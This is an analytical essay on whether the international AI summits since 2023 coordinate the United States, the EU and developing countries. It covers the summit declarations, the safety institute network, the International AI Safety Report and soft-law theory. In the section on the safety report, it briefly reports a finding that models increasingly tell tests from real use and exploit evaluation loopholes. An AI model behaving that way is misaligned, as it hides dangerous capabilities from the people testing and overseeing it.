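# Can International AI Safety Summits Coordinate the United States, the European Union and Developing Countries?

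## The summits since 2023 and what counts as coordination

At international AI summits, governments, companies and researchers discuss how states should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Four have taken place since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. Each of the first four ended with a written statement that governments endorsed but that was not legally binding.

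The series began with a concern about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build such models, but the models also affect people in other countries. Suppose a company in California trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A criminal group in another country rents access under a false name or, if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), downloads a copy. The group then uses it to shut down a hospital's records system in Nairobi. Kenya's police have no authority over the company and little chance of reaching the attackers. Kenya could ban the model and still suffer the attack, because the hospital runs the same commercial software as hospitals elsewhere.

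Only the US government can set rules for the Californian company where it is based, and it may hesitate to do so if it expects a Chinese developer to release something similar a few months later. Every country would be safer if all developers took care, but a country may fall behind if only its own developers do. This gives governments a reason to talk to each other about frontier AI even when they trust their own regulators.

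### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The table gives the main texts from each summit and some of the larger developing countries (low- and middle-income countries) that endorsed them.

| Summit and host | Date | Attendance | Text and number of endorsers | United States | EU | China | Larger developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park (UK) | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya |
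| AI Seoul Summit (South Korea, with the UK) | 21–22 May 2024 | A small leaders' session and a wider ministers' session | Seoul Declaration, from the leaders: 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Kenya, Philippines |
| AI Action Summit, Paris (France, with India) | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet: 58 countries, plus the EU and other bodies | No | Yes | Yes | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya |
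| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi (India) | 16–21 February 2026 | Delegations from over 100 countries, with more than 20 heads of state | New Delhi Declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya |

The EU endorsed every intergovernmental text from the summits. The United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, and China endorsed neither of the intergovernmental texts from Seoul. The United States and China therefore endorsed the same document only at Bletchley and New Delhi. Seoul also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), in which AI companies rather than governments made voluntary promises.

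Endorsement by developing countries is less consistent than the totals suggest. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the New Delhi Declaration omits Pakistan, as well as Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris. A signature is also a poor measure of influence. Two Swiss ministries, UVEK (environment, transport, energy and communications) and EDA (foreign affairs), reviewed the series while deciding whether to host a summit. In their government papers, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), they judged that industrialised states had shaped the first three summits. The exception they named was India, whose prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened the Paris summit jointly with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and announced there that India would hold the next one.

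As the guest list grew, the summits' official subject widened from safety to the uses and economic benefits of AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted Bletchley to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its dangers. The Bletchley declaration set an agenda of "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and building national policies to address them. The title of the Seoul leaders' declaration included innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France renamed the event an "AI Action Summit" and gave most of the attention to the uses of AI in fields such as medicine, farming and climate. According to UVEK and EDA, France also wanted to present itself as a centre of innovative technology, and participants outbid one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. India chose the word "impact" and organised its summit around seven pillars. One concerned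 trustworthy AI, and most of the others concerned access, skills and economic use.

Part of this change follows from who attended. A government with no frontier developer has less to contribute to a discussion of how developers should test their models, and more interest in whether its citizens can use the technology. But the hosts' ambitions matter at least as much, since France and India both used their summits to promote a national industry. The two causes are hard to separate with only four summits to compare.

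Several newer meetings in 2026 stand outside the series:

- On 6 July the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.
- In September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September Call) at the UN.
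- On 9 November governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris (the November Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call), a separate text from the summit statement of February 2025.
- On 23 November Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

### How governments write a summit text

The summit series has no founding charter, and governments do not vote on who hosts. UVEK and EDA found no formal procedure for choosing a host, only an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. Switzerland secured the 2027 summit by asking to host it. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of UVEK, told other governments of Swiss interest at Bletchley and again in Paris. Swiss officials then sought the agreement of their Indian counterparts, which they still lacked as they prepared their interim report to the government. The Swiss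 president, Guy Parmelin, announced Geneva as the next venue during the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The host has a good deal of power over the result. It picks the theme, decides whom to invite and sets up any preparatory groups (India had seven, one for each pillar). Its officials then write a first draft and circulate it to the invited governments. Diplomats and technical officials in those governments send back changes, usually over weeks, and the host looks for wording acceptable to every government whose endorsement it wants. A government that dislikes a phrase can ask for its removal and, if the host refuses, can withhold its endorsement. By the time leaders or ministers arrive, most of the text is normally settled and their part is to endorse it. When the bargaining failed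 in Paris, France published the statement without two of the countries that mattered most to frontier AI, and neither faced a formal penalty for refusing.

Such a text is a non-binding declaration, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. National parliaments do not have to approve it, and a new government can drop its predecessor's endorsement without notice. These are weaknesses if the aim is to constrain a reluctant state, but they also explain how 90 countries could agree on one document within a few months.

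The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who led the negotiations, said in New Delhi that they had involved 55 countries (Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*). Governments that sign the treaty must still ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. From then on, the countries that ratified it owe one another compliance under international law.

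The Council of Europe convention is binding but not strict. It leaves countries wide discretion over how to meet its general principles, and no inspectors visit developers to check compliance. An agreement's legal form does not determine how much it changes behaviour, so it helps to measure the change in behaviour directly.

### Four levels of coordination

Coordination can mean anything from reading the same report to submitting to the same inspector. Four levels cover most of that range.

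Shared evidence is the least demanding form of coordination, because a government can accept every finding without changing its own policies. Governments agree on a common source of facts about what AI models can do and what harm they might cause, and each draws its own conclusions. The obvious example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after Bletchley. An international panel of experts published the first edition in January 2025 and the second shortly before the New Delhi summit.

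Common testing methods and standards require more, because the parties have to agree on procedure. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched one during the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own in the same week, and after Seoul a group of such bodies formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institute network). If its British and Singaporean members gave the same model the same hacking tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring, their results would be comparable. Without common methods, two governments could agree that no company should release a dangerously capable model and still disagree about which models are dangerously capable.

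Mutual adjustment of national policy is the level of coordination at which a government changes its own laws or practice in response to, or in exchange for, what other governments do. The Seoul Declaration's goal of "interoperable" rules suggests this kind of adjustment. For example, South Korea and the EU might each amend their rules so that a company can satisfy both authorities with a single report of a serious accident.

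Mutual adjustment is difficult to prove. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. The White House had its own reasons for acting, so the shared subject and timing don't show that the order resulted from the summit. It counts as mutual adjustment only if Washington would have done less, or acted differently, without the other governments. The same test applies to any national law passed soon after a summit.

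Enforceable limits are the most demanding level. States agree on something developers may not do, someone outside the developer checks compliance, and violations have consequences. For example, governments might forbid the release of any model that passes an agreed threshold on a hacking test until independent inspectors have approved its safeguards. They could cut off exports of advanced chips to a country that lets its companies ignore the rule. No summit text from Bletchley to New Delhi contains such a limit.

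The levels depend on one another to some extent. A limit on dangerous capabilities is unworkable without a test that both sides accept, and nobody will pay for the test without some shared belief in the danger. But governments can reach the levels out of order. For example, two governments can align their reporting rules while their scientists still disagree about how to measure a model.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

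The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It names two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety has therefore returned to the headline agenda, though only as part of the second priority. The organisers have deliberately left room in the programme for new developments, which is sensible because they set it ten months ahead.

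When the Swiss government declared its interest in hosting a summit in June 2025, it said it wanted to shape the international debate and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. It was more open about local interests in its internal papers, where UVEK and EDA worried that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of its digital policy from Geneva to New York and that Gulf states were courting international organisations. A successful summit would help Geneva keep its place as a seat of such organisations.

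To save money, they also proposed inviting ministers rather than heads of government. They estimated that a ministerial summit would cost about 5 million Swiss francs, compared with roughly 43 million for Britain's, and that inviting leaders would add several million for security and protocol. The estimate has since risen to around 6 million, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in overall charge of coordination and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political results.

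An early consultation for the 2027 Geneva summit consisted of a roundtable and an online call. The call had drawn 55 written submissions by the time of ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). More events will follow under the name "Road to Geneva". At the UN dialogue in July, Rösti said that Switzerland would press for developing countries to participate and for governance that works in practice. Speaking for about forty countries, he also asked for companies, researchers and civil society to be included in decision-making, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

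Swiss politicians disagree about what the Geneva summit should produce. The Federal Council wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the event, which could include shared evidence or common testing but would not commit anyone to limits. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that by October members of parliament from every political group were asking for the summit to centre on global AI risks. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further with a motion for the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

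A separate motion, with backers in all parliamentary groups, asks for ambition and matching funding, and the government supports it. This account comes from one of the motion's promoters, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, so his claim that ministers have become keener deserves some caution. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants two things from the summit: an international basis for handling extreme risks, like the one that already exists for nuclear energy, and independent capacity to test models, which for now are largely tested by their makers.

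## The case that the summits have achieved something

Part of the independent testing capacity that Andrey wants from Geneva already exists in a modest form. Supporters count it among the summits' results, along with a regular scientific report and a set of safety promises by AI companies. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in the most detail. It is a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, when only the Bletchley and Seoul summits had taken place, and it judges both successful.

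The memo's 30 authors include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes, so it is not only a Western view. But it also draws on people involved in the summits. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the 30, chairs the scientific report, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. The memo describes itself as a practical guide rather than academic research. It explains how summits can work but doesn't test that explanation against cases where no summit took place.

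### Filling a gap, keeping a rhythm and prompting action

By 2023 governments could discuss AI in the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN, but Velasco and colleagues argue that none of these forums dealt specifically with the most capable models. Membership was a problem too, since the G7 excludes China and the UN includes almost everyone. Britain could choose the guests and subject of its Bletchley summit, so it could invite both the United States and China to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The memo compares this focus to that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and attributes the treaty's success partly to its clear scope.

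This argument fits the first two summits better than the later ones. The memo advised future hosts to keep advanced AI at the centre, with a core group of leading AI countries working on it, but France and India broadened the agenda. The UN now also covers some of the same subjects. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven fields that the report covers, from the science of AI to culture and child safety. A forum devoted to frontier AI would still add to the panel's work, but it is less clear that the summit series is such a forum.

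The memo also argues that summits set deadlines, which make promises harder to put off. If another summit is a few months away, officials and companies know that someone will ask what they have done since the last one. At Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to promise to present their plans for managing severe risks at the Paris summit. The scientific report followed the same calendar, with an interim version for Seoul, a full edition for Paris and a second edition for New Delhi.

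The intervals have been growing, though. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul and New Delhi a year after Paris, and Geneva will follow after sixteen months. Velasco and colleagues favoured a slower pace because summits every six months would strain the organisers and might become repetitive. They proposed a yearly summit, with a smaller technical meeting in between to check progress on earlier promises. Sixteen months is a long time in frontier AI, and without such a meeting participants will feel little pressure from the next deadline.

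The memo also argues that summits prompt governments and companies to act, mainly because heads of government attend. A prime minister who is about to host or address a summit wants something to announce and asks officials to prepare it. Similarly, once a chief executive has publicly promised to publish a safety policy, the company's safety staff can point to that promise when colleagues want to release a model quickly. The memo suggests that the summits strengthened such teams, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

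In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025. In these documents, a developer explains how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. A later section examines how well companies kept their Seoul commitments. Velasco and colleagues add that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, so voluntary commitments influenced how a binding law is applied.

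*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that partners in non-binding agreements take on the agreed standards as national commitments, and that each state remains responsible for turning them into law. On this view, the summits have a role near the start of lawmaking. But a government can stop at the commitment, and nobody outside the country can make it legislate.

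### Why governments choose soft law

In 2000, the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered an explanation of why states often choose weak agreements on purpose. Snidal also co-wrote the memo, so the memo and the theory are not independent. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts Abbott and Snidal's definition and summarises their argument.

Abbott and Snidal describe international agreements along three dimensions:

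- Obligation: whether the parties are legally bound.
- Precision: how exactly the text states what they must do.
- Delegation: whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret and apply the rules.

Hard law is strong on obligation, precision and delegation of authority to an outside body, and an agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of them. The Bletchley Declaration is very soft because it creates no legal duty, describes its aims in general terms and gives no outside body any authority. The Seoul commitments are also non-binding but more precise, because they specify a document to publish and a date. The Council of Europe's AI convention is strong on obligation but weak on precision.

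In this theory, soft law is quicker and easier to negotiate, because a government that risks no penalty has less reason to fight over every word. This matters more as the number of parties grows. Soft law also has a lower "sovereignty cost", meaning that a state gives up less control over its own decisions. The United States and China both regard frontier AI as a matter of national security, and neither would probably have accepted foreign inspectors at a first meeting, but both were able to endorse a declaration at Bletchley.

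Uncertainty about how AI will develop is another reason to prefer declarations to treaties. Suppose governments had written a treaty in 2023 that applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models after their initial training, so a model below the threshold might now be more dangerous than one that was above it in 2023. Governments can replace a declaration at the next summit, but they would have to renegotiate the treaty, and some might refuse.

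The same theory explains when soft law is a poor choice. According to Shaffer and Pollack, states tend to prefer hard law when cooperation would bring great benefits but cheating is tempting and harms the others. A limit on dangerous models would fit that description well, since a country that quietly ignored it could gain a commercial or military lead. A government gains little by cheating on an agreement to share scientific evidence. Abbott and Snidal's argument therefore supports soft agreements on evidence and testing, where the summits have produced lasting institutions, better than it supports soft agreements on limits.

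### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat for the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

Governments can comment on drafts of the report through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate, but they cannot veto the text. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count nominees from the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A separate team of more than 30 people writes the report. Specialists review early drafts of the chapters, and then the panel reviews the combined text, along with companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior scientists. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations.

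Governments approve the summaries for policymakers of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. This is slow, but it makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. The AI report does not need government approval, so its writers can work faster and no state can delete a paragraph it dislikes. But ministers can also ignore its conclusions without contradicting anything their governments have signed.

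The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They wanted to complement the UN panel rather than repeat its work. They sort the remaining risks into three groups:

- Malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.
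- Malfunctions, from ordinary unreliability to loss of human control.
- Systemic risks, which in this edition are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

The rest deals with managing these risks, including safeguards, the problems of models with published weights, and society's ability to absorb harm. One finding is that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a test before release may miss a dangerous capability. Governments would have to deal with this problem before basing the rules of any future agreement on test results.

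A yearly report has trouble keeping up with its subject. In February 2026 the report found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The team had published two shorter updates between the first and second editions because so much had changed.

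The United States no longer backs the report. The Department of Commerce lent its name to the 2025 edition. In 2026 American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed, and the United States is not on the list of countries that nominated panel members. The department did not respond when journalists asked why. The US government did still endorse a summit text later the same month, the New Delhi Declaration.

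The report was published despite the decision. Researchers at American universities still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. But the report was meant to give governments a shared starting point, and the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, has not accepted it as one.

### The institutes and their joint tests

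At the Seoul summit, ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later their technical bodies met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement of 21 November 2024 lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Kenya is the only developing country among them. China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, is not a member, and neither is India.

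Joint testing is the network's most practical activity. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts that were not in a given text, and its abilities in several languages. Singapore then led a larger exercise on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers found that the models' safeguards varied by language and were often weaker outside English. They also found that automated graders, language models that mark other models' answers, sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

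This second finding matters for comparing results across borders, because an institute that relies on an automated grader and one that pays native speakers may disagree about whether the same answer was safe. A third exercise, in 2025, covered the danger that AI agents might leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the models' scores.

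The joint exercises have helped institutes agree on how to measure a model, but they have not determined whether a company may release one. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all publicly available before the institutes tested them together.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members gave the network its present name and made Britain its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a new focus that suited the group's long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the missing word. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still listed all ten founding members, including the United States, whose new administration had been cool towards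 talk of AI safety. The new name may have made it easier for Washington to stay, and it describes the joint exercises more accurately than the old one did.

The network is more than a summit announcement, because it has kept working between summits. Its members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). But the network depends on the strength of its member institutes, and the American one is in difficulty.

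The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others hope this will bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If the center does not share its results, the other members lose the partner closest to most frontier developers.

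Some supporters see the network of institutes as a first step towards an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a path to such an agency. The institutes would first test frontier models and build up their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the summits, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. He expected the early institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Two years later, the institutes and the network exist, but the summits have not produced the safeguards that were meant to come next.

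### Whether governments would have acted anyway

Most of these bodies appeared after a summit, but the timing does not prove that the summits led to their creation, just as it does not prove that a summit led to President Biden's order of October 2023. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, a year before Bletchley, and political leaders in many countries were worried about AI. That worry could have led them both to attend summits and to found institutes.

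Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. A state complies with a rule if its behaviour matches the rule for any reason, but the rule is effective only if it changed that behaviour. A government that signs a statement about AI testing and then opens an institute has complied, but it may have already planned to open the institute before it signed.

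Rishi Sunak's government had set up a taskforce on frontier AI months before the Bletchley summit, and Britain's AI safety institute grew out of it. Sunak wanted both the institute and the summit, so the summit can hardly explain the institute, although it gave him an occasion to announce it. The EU created its AI Office to help enforce the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before the summits began. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up their institutes during 2024. They may have followed the example set at Bletchley, but the timing would look the same if each had simply reacted to the technology.

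Velasco and colleagues concede part of this objection. The high-level commitment at the summits, they say, might owe much to the personal efforts of leaders in host countries such as Britain and France. They add that the early hosts knew a good deal about frontier AI, and later hosts might not. On this reading, summits can help an energetic leader get things done but achieve little by themselves.

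Evidence from inside governments would help show whether the summits led countries to set up AI safety institutes. A budget paper might show that officials brought forward an institute's opening to have it ready for a summit, or a minister might say they approved one only after foreign colleagues had asked. Comparing countries that attended with those that did not would provide weaker evidence, because hosts tend to invite governments that are already interested in AI.

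The case for the summits is stronger where the result needed several governments. South Korea could open an institute alone, but founding a network required other countries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly credits the series with the network and the company commitments, rather than with individual institutes. But the United States and Britain had already agreed outside the summits, in April 2024, to test models together. Such two-country agreements might have grown into a similar group, though probably a smaller one and perhaps without Kenya.

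The scientific report has the most direct link to a summit, because the governments at Bletchley asked for it. The UN's own scientific panel gives a rough idea of what might have happened without Bletchley. The UN set up the panel in August 2025, and the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, more than two years after the interim version of the summit report. Without the summit report, Britain might have commissioned its own study, and the UN might have moved faster. But a British study would have had more trouble attracting nominees from China, India and Brazil, and without Bletchley those governments would probably have waited considerably longer for a scientific assessment that their own experts had helped to review.

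## The case that non-binding declarations change little

Some critics of the summits' declarations still admire the scientific report. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford praised the report and thought France was dangerously wrong to dismiss it. He called the statement that governments endorsed in Paris "ill-advised" because, in his view, it focused on the wrong issues and split the countries that had agreed at Bletchley.

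Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on severe risks from AI, was harsher. Euronews (2025) quoted him as saying that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards for international collaboration. He also called the Paris summit a "belly-flop" and said it almost felt like an attempt to undo Bletchley, according to TIME's *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*. His institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report, wrote that the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

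After the New Delhi summit, much of the criticism came from people who worry about other harms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and thought the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). Amnesty International pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, and argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules (JURIST, *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, 2026). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) described complaints that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups had been physically shut out.

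Tegmark wants a treaty that makes governments keep very capable future models under control, while Amnesty wants one that makes them stop using certain existing systems. But they agree that a government can endorse a summit declaration and carry on exactly as before. The New Delhi Declaration is a good test of this claim because it has the most endorsers, including the United States and China.

### What governments agreed to in New Delhi

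The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has sixteen sentences in which the endorsing governments do something, not counting an opening statement of belief. The table sorts these sentences by main verb.

| Verb | Sentences | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "take note of" | 6 | A charter on access to AI; a collection of successful AI uses; a network of scientific institutions; a platform for sharing practices; principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook; a playbook on infrastructure |
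| "recognize" | 6 | The importance of affordable access, of security and of collaboration on adoption; the benefits of better research infrastructure; a shared library of tools called the Trusted AI Commons; principles on efficient AI |
| "underscore" | 1 | The importance of energy-efficient AI |
| "acknowledge" | 1 | The summit's contribution to international cooperation |
| "will work to" | 1 | Fostering a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity |
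| "remain committed to" | 1 | Advancing "shared aspirations" for the benefits of AI |

In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note" of a document acknowledges that it exists without approving it. A government that "recognizes" something goes slightly further but still makes no promise. Only the last two rows concern what governments will do, and neither contains a task, a date or a way to tell whether a government has done its part, so it is hard to see how a government could break this declaration.

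The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times, while "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not occur. The closest it comes to these subjects is a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. The section could be useful if the Trusted AI Commons becomes a good collection of tests. But security usually means protecting a system against attackers, which doesn't cover a model that causes harm by itself or an authorised user who misuses it.

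The declaration omits two measures that campaigners had asked for. In a letter before the summit, Aguirre and Tegmark (2026) recommended joint mechanisms for evaluating "extreme-risk AI capabilities" and a larger role for developing countries in work on biosecurity and loss of control.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives nearly the opposite result on the same count. "Safety" occurs twelve times and "risk" eighteen, while "voluntary" and "non-binding" do not occur. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

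At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding" of potential risks and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they again referred to "deepening our understanding", this time of "the potential security aspects", and noted that it "remains important". Models had become far more capable in the 27 months between the two summits.

The wider guest list does not fully explain the change. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk". The Paris statement had already opened with actions "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

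The promises made at Bletchley were also weak. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, described that summit as the closest governments have come to concrete commitments with tangible requirements for companies, but the declaration hardly supports this. Its governments "resolve" four times to act, but only to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and keep talking. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" soften the text five times. The shift from Bletchley to New Delhi was therefore mainly a change of subject, from dangers to benefits, and a move from weak promises to almost none.

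### What changed in the last days of negotiation

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials in Brussels sent to the EU's member states on 10 February 2026, six days before the New Delhi summit opened. Apart from the list of endorsers, it differs from the final text only in spelling, grammar and punctuation (for example, "to fostering" became "to foster"). All ten uses of "voluntary" in the final text were already in the draft.

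The leaders who came to New Delhi did not change any of the declaration's commitments. This counts against the idea that leaders' attendance produces stronger promises in the declaration, though leaders may still have prompted announcements at home. India delayed the release by a day to gather more signatures. Free Malaysia Today reported that 86 countries had signed at the time of release, and the ministry's list has 90.

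The comparison cannot show who removed what. The draft was labelled "revised", so governments had bargained over at least one earlier version. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, may have insisted on the repeated use of "voluntary", but India had its own reasons to emphasise access and growth, and other governments may have wanted the same wording.

### Promising what one would have done anyway

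Even if every government kept every summit promise, this would be weak evidence that the promises mattered, for reasons Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties, even without penalties, and who concluded that penalties matter little.

Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music lessons have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few wrong notes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance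 may only mean that they agreed to something easy.

To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by secretly keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The agreement holds only if this temporary gain is smaller than the loss from the retaliation that follows, with later losses counting for slightly less.

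As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues give the example of the SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both sides had planned. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer largely put into writing cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they point out that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is awkward for supporters of the AI summits, who like to compare them with the protocol.

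The argument fits the New Delhi Declaration well. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government endorsed the declaration the same week. It could do both because nothing in the text required the United States to change its policy. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interpreted the endorsement more hopefully, as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Both interpretations can be right, but the number of endorsers is then a poor measure of success, since a text that requires less will usually attract more of them.

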